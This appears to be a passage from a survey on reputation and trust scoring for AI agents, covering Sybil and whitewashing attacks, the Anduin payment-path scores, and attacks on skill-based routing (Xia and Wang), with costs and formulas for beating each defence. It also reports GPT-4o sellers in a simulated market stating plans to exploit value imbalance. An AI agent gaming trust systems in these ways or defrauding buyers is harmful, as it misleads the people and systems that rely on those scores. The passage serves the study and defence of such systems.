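Other reputation systems share the weakness that the tester exploited in EigenTrust. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of who trusts whom, not on which agent is which. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its standing by adding fake identities.

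In the proof, a coder that isn't the top-rated agent creates a fake twin of every agent in the network and makes the twins trust one another exactly as the originals do. The originals and the twins now form identical patterns, so a symmetric function has to give each twin the same score as its original. The coder's twin of the top agent therefore ties for first place. The only symmetric functions this attack doesn't work on give every agent the same score, so they are useless.

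Starting from the asker's own trusted contacts breaks the symmetry. If the planner is asking, it can tell the originals from the twins because its trust never reaches the twins. However, a trusted starting point isn't enough by itself to prevent gains from fake accounts. EigenTrust with a pre-trusted planner isn't symmetric, yet the tester still gained from a fake account.

The function must also stop fake accounts from multiplying the trust that reaches them. One way is to treat balances as the capacities of pipes and measure the maximum flow from the asker to the target. In the example, the planner can send 2 units directly to the tester. It can send up to 6 to the coder, but only 3 can continue from there to the tester, so the tester's score is 5. Trust can reach a fake account only through the tester, so no fake account can score more than 5, and any trust it sends back doesn't raise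 the tester's score.

*AgentValve*, a system for authorising payments between agents, also relies on the fact that creating identities inside the attacker's part of the network cannot increase the trust that honest agents extend to that part.

Maximum flow still leaves some room for manipulation. The tester could give ten fake accounts a score of 5 each and fill a list of recommendations with them. It could also harm a rival by cutting off trust that reaches the rival through the tester. Since the scores depend on who is asking, an agent no longer has a single public reputation.

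### Anduin and payment paths

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to payments, which are harder to fake than ratings. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay automatically when it requests something from a website. The data cover 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains, between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

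Anduin looks for paths from a buyer to a seller it has never used. Each path runs through a seller the buyer already pays and then through another customer of that seller, called a co-user. Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. One co-user has paid $8 to this seller and $8 to a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways of scoring the new seller:

- The plain flow score is 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4.
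- The summed score treats each co-user separately and adds the results, 4 and 1, to get 5.
- The amplified score multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who paid the new seller and lets them share the total. The result is 8.

An attacker loses little more than the transaction fees when its fake buyers pay its own seller, because it gets the money back. But to create a path, the fake buyers must also pay a seller that the real buyer already uses, and the attacker can't recover that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that none of the three scores can exceed what the attacker spends at outside sellers, however many fake buyers it creates.

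They tested the scores on 813 buyers who later paid a seller that was new to them. The scores ranked an average of 381 candidates per buyer, and the researchers checked whether the seller each buyer chose came first. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to get its own seller recommended.

| Ranking rule | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
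|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount co-users spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified score predicted purchases about as well as counting co-users did, but first place cost the attacker 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of the $41,331 that all these buyers had spent. A more selective attack is relatively cheaper. First place in the largest buyer's recommendations would have cost $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. With co-user counting, it would have cost $1.86.

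The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses, which may be hard to guarantee. Suppose the attacker once sold the buyer a genuine service for $1. The attacker's fake buyers can now pay the seller of that service, and the money returns to the attacker. Under the summed and amplified rules, each fake buyer could add $1 to the score of a second, fraudulent seller at the cost of two transaction fees, about 3.4 cents in total. A hundred fake buyers would add $100 for $3.40. The plain flow score would rise by at most $1 this way, but it predicts buyers' choices much less accurately.

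A payment also counts in the seller's favour even if the buyer gets a useless answer and never returns. Ramji and colleagues measured how well Anduin predicts the next purchase, not whether the purchase turned out well. Their 813 buyers may be unusual, because only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days before the test bought anything in the following 30 days.

### Whitewashing and the price of distrust

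An agent can also use fake identities one after another, cheating under one name, then abandoning it and returning as a newcomer. This practice, known as whitewashing, benefits the agent whenever newcomers have a better standing than known cheats. Under Cairn's formula, for example, an agent with a composite score of 0.3 can register again and immediately start at 0.5.

Treating newcomers no better than known cheats removes this advantage, but it also harms honest newcomers. Suppose an established agent earns 1 point per job by working honestly, or 5 points once by cheating. If newcomers must work without profit for k jobs before anyone trusts them, an agent that keeps cheating and returning averages 5/(k + 1) points per job. Working honestly earns more only if k is at least 5. Every honest newcomer therefore has to do at least five jobs without profit, because nobody can tell it from a returning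 cheat.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that in a large population where names are free and players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than imposing such dues on newcomers.

On ERC-8004, an agent that refused to hire anyone without a record would rule out about four fifths of the registered agents in Xiong and colleagues' study, because only about a fifth had any rating. EigenTrust gives newcomers and known cheats the same score of zero, so it has users choose a source with a zero score 10% of the time. This gives newcomers a chance to prove themselves, though users will sometimes get a cheat. In Anduin, a new seller has no score until a co-user buys from it.

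Requiring a deposit is another way to make a new name expensive. One commenter in the ERC-8004 discussion proposed that each agent put up money in proportion to the value of the jobs it wants, and lose part of it if independent validators confirm that it cheated. Clients could then trust a newcomer sooner, but honest agents that couldn't afford the deposit would be shut out, and the system would need validators that cheaters don't control.

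An ERC-8004 agent may also be able to avoid the low trust given to newcomers by buying an established identity, since owners can transfer them. After the sale, the identity would keep its old ratings even though a different party ran the agent, so those ratings would be out of date. The blockchain records every transfer, so a client could ignore ratings from before the latest transfer.

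## Skill-specific trust and borrowed evidence

An agent's record can mislead even if its identity has never been sold, because the next job may need a different skill. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) ask whether an agent should have one trust score or one for each skill. A single score hides differences between an agent's skills, but separate scores may rest on very few trials. One compromise is to count results in related skills towards each skill's score at a reduced weight. Xia and Wang find that this helps in some conditions, but it can also give an agent a perfect score in a skill it has never tried.

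### A weighted average across skills

Xia and Wang consider only tasks whose outcome a program can check, so they don't need to account for dishonest reporters. They estimate an agent's success rate in a target skill with a weighted average of its results. Trials in the target skill have weight 1, trials in related skills have a weight β between 0 and 1, and all others have weight 0.

Suppose a coder has succeeded at one of two database fixes and 18 of 20 web page fixes, and the two skills are related. Its estimate for database work is

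(1 + 18β) / (2 + 20β).

With β at 0, there is no borrowing and the estimate is 0.50. With β at 0.1, it is 0.70. With β at 1, every trial counts equally and the estimate is 0.86. If all skills are treated as related, setting β to 1 gives the agent one global score.

An adaptive version multiplies β by the correlation between agents' results in the two skills, and borrows nothing if the correlation is negative.

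The system sends each task to the agent with the highest estimate for the skill it requires. Routing regret is the true success rate of the best available agent minus that of the chosen one, averaged over the skills. If the best agent for phone tasks succeeds 90% of the time and the system picks one that succeeds 70% of the time, the regret for phone tasks is 0.2.

### When separate scores help

Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills in two related groups. When the agents differed greatly and had only one trial per skill, borrowing evidence reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. Borrowing helped less with more trials, because an agent's direct results were already a good guide. When the agents were similar, a single global score was good enough. When the skills were uncorrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made choices slightly worse, but the adaptive version avoided this.

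A little borrowing achieved nearly all of the gain. In one test, regret fell from 0.160 to 0.109 by the time β reached 0.1. This is probably because borrowing mainly breaks ties. Suppose each agent has one pass-or-fail trial in the target skill and one in a related skill. Several agents will probably have passed the target trial, and any positive β ranks those that also passed the related trial first. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the estimates but not their order.

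For a test on real agents, Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated consumer apps. They compared 14 agents on 168 tasks and treated each task's main app, such as phone or Spotify, as the skill.

| Agent chosen | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The best overall, for every task | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
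| The best for each task, with hindsight | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing by app raised the average score by 0.041. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

Even this gain may be partly luck, because the best agent for each app was chosen and scored on the same results. If two equally able agents each succeed half the time on 24 separate tasks, the one that happens to do better will score about 6 percentage points above its true success rate on average. The AppWorld agents all did the same tasks, which reduces this effect, but the gain in tasks completed was only 5.4 points.

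The gain also varied as it would if it came from luck. It was largest, at 0.059 to 0.089, when Xia and Wang split the tasks by difficulty, which left only 9 to 12 trials per agent and app. It was smallest on the harder set, which had about 48 trials per agent and app. They attribute the pattern to correlation between skills, which was higher where the gain was smaller. Choosing agents on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

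The 14 agents also ran on old models, such as GPT-4o. In *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a simple agent on GPT-5.4 completed 82.1% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test set. That is more than the older agents would have completed even if the system had picked the best one for every task. Upgrading the model would therefore have helped far more than choosing by skill.

Language models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single general factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. This makes it more legitimate to borrow evidence about one skill when estimating another, but it also makes it harder for separate scores to improve on a global one. Xia and Wang expect larger gains from separate scores as more specialised agents appear.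 In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the general factor's share fell from 92% to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which hints at a trend towards specialisation, but the two figures come from groups of only eight and four models.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

A single score can mislead even within one skill if the tasks differ in difficulty. Qiao (2026, *CADMAS-CTX*) tested a team of three GPT-4o agents on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark with three difficulty levels. One system assigned tasks using a single score for each agent on each skill, while Qiao's used a separate score for each difficulty level. Both solved about 48% of the easiest tasks, but on the hardest, the single-score system solved 5.1% and Qiao's solved 18.0%. The single-score system kept sending hard tasks to the coding specialist because that agent had succeeded at easy ones.

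Qiao's system also subtracts half the estimate's standard deviation from its mean, which penalises agents it has little evidence about. In a coding test, using separate scores instead of a single score raised the success rate on repairs that involved several dependent pieces of code from 8.4% to 18.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 24.8%.

(The amount of help matters too. Chu and Huang point out that a partner's success under guidance is limited evidence of how it would do alone.)

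People have long exploited the mistake seen in Qiao's tests, where nobody was cheating. In online markets, a seller can build a reputation on honest sales of cheap goods and then cheat on expensive ones. *ReputationPro* (2013) calls this the value imbalance problem and mentions a Californian who took more than $300,000 this way. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) traces the study of such tactics to Kerr and Cohen's 2006 work. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), Kerr and Cohen objected that researchers often tested trust systems only against agents that cheat at random.

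Language models can come up with the tactic themselves. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o sellers in a simulated market about their plans. The sellers had not been told to cheat, but in 23.2% of these checks they said they intended to exploit value imbalance. The figure measures stated plans, not completed frauds.

The dishonest seller could deliver the expensive goods but chooses not to, whereas the agent in Xia and Wang's version of the attack can't do the harder job.

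### A perfect score in an untried skill

Suppose an agent has succeeded in all B of its trials in an easy skill and has never tried the target skill. Its estimate for the target skill is

βB / βB = 1.

The weight β and B both appear in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. A small β therefore doesn't lower the estimate, and one easy success counts as much as a thousand. A rival with 20 direct trials, a success rate of 0.8 and no related results has a lower estimate, 0.8, so the system sends the work to the agent that has never done it.

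Even an honest agent that has only taken notes, and has done it perfectly, would get a score of 1.0 for phone tasks if the system treated the two skills as related.

Xia and Wang measured the possible harm with these two AppWorld skills, whose results had a correlation of 0.86 across the honest agents. They added an attacker that had a perfect record in the notes app but could not do phone tasks. The attacker took over the phone tasks at every β from 0.05 upwards, and the formula implies that any positive β would be enough. Routing regret rose from 0 to 0.94.

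That figure is a worst case. It appears to cover only phone tasks, where the best honest agent scores about 0.94 and the attacker is assumed to score zero. An attacker that scored 0.60 would cause a regret of 0.34.

The attack also corrupts the test a defender would use to decide whether separate scores are worthwhile. The test takes the score from choosing agents by skill and subtracts the score of the best agent overall. With only honest agents, the result for phone tasks was +0.19, which clearly favors separate scores. But the attacker's overall average is a perfect 1.0 because it comes entirely from notes tasks. If the defender counts the attacker as the best agent overall, the result becomes 0.94 − 1, or −0.06.

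The defender would then conclude that separate scores are harmful. But returning to one global score would make things worse, because the attacker's global score is also 1.0, so the attacker would receive every kind of task.

Verifying agents' records protects against exaggerated claims, but not against Xia and Wang's attacker. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated agents that could exaggerate their own quality. Choosing the agent with the highest claimed quality gave an average result of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random, while choosing by verified quality was close to optimal. Xia and Wang's attacker really did complete the notes tasks, so a perfect audit would confirm its record. The system's mistake is to infer from that record that the attacker can be trusted with phone tasks.

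### Refusing to borrow without direct evidence

Xia and Wang's remedy is a gate that lets an agent borrow evidence only if it has at least one direct trial in the target skill. The gate brought the attacker's regret back to 0 and kept the +0.19 benefit of separate scores.

The other defences tested did not work. The adaptive version failed because notes and phone results were correlated among honest agents, so it still borrowed evidence between the two skills, which the attack relied on. Capping the contribution of borrowed evidence also failed. A detector identified the attackers perfectly, but its warnings have no effect unless the system acts on them. The attack was no weaker when the attacker split the easy record among several Sybil identities, because each identity needs only one easy success.

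An attacker can still get through the gate by attempting the target skill and failing. With k failed target trials and B easy successes, its estimate is

βB / (βB + k).

To beat a rival with a score of 0.8 when β is 0.1, an attacker needs more than 40 easy successes for each failure. In the AppWorld test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 easy successes to take over the phone tasks. Attackers with two or more failures didn't succeed, but Xia and Wang tried no more than 64 easy successes, and the formula suggests that a longer record would eventually have worked. They describe the requirement as steep, but that depends on the easy skill. A program that takes notes could build up hundreds of successes with little effort.

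A lucky success is even more useful to an attacker than a failure. One success in the target skill opens the gate and gives an agent with a perfect record on easy tasks an estimate of 1.0. An agent that succeeds at phone tasks 30% of the time could keep registering under new names until its first attempt under one of them succeeded, which would take three or four tries on average. Its record on easy tasks would then limit how much later failures lowered its estimate. With 24 easy successes, one direct success and one direct failure, its estimate would be 0.77 at a β of 0.1, compared with 0.50 without borrowing.

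The gate may also disadvantage honest newcomers. It prevents borrowing when an agent has no other evidence to offer, so the formula gives no estimate. Xia and Wang's results don't measure this effect because their honest agents averaged 24 trials in each skill. *AgentReputation* (2026) suggests that newcomers could put up larger deposits, start with jobs in an isolated test environment or complete demonstration tasks, but says the right balance is still unknown. A few test jobs would also make it harder for an agent to pass the gate through one lucky success.

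Another weakness is easier to repair. Xia and Wang argue that limiting β or the number of easy trials can't stop the attack, because both cancel. This is true of their formula, but only because it has no prior. Adding the one imaginary success and one imaginary failure of the Beta count changes the attacker's estimate to

(βB + 1) / (βB + 2).

At a β of 0.1, one easy success now gives an estimate of only 0.52. The rival's 16 successes in 20 trials give 0.77, and the attacker needs at least 25 easy successes to beat that. With the flat prior, a limit on borrowing also works. Qiao's system borrows the equivalent of at most about two trials, which would hold the attacker to about 0.75 however long its easy record was. The penalty for thin evidence would lower its score further.

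Qiao's own system, however, starts from the agent's stated confidence in itself rather than a flat prior, so an agent that claimed to be certain of success would begin with a score of 1.0 and no penalty. Qiao assumes that agents are cooperative, and this starting point would be unsafe without that assumption.

The strictest option is never to borrow evidence from another skill. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) takes this approach in a program that decides which agent to believe when two of them write conflicting facts to a shared memory. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 the first time it writes about medicine. For high-stakes decisions, the program uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval instead of the plain success rate. By that measure, a rival with 16 successes in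 20 attempts scores 0.58, and a newcomer that never fails needs six successes in that skill to overtake it. A record in another skill doesn't reduce that number, even for an honest agent whose skills do carry over.
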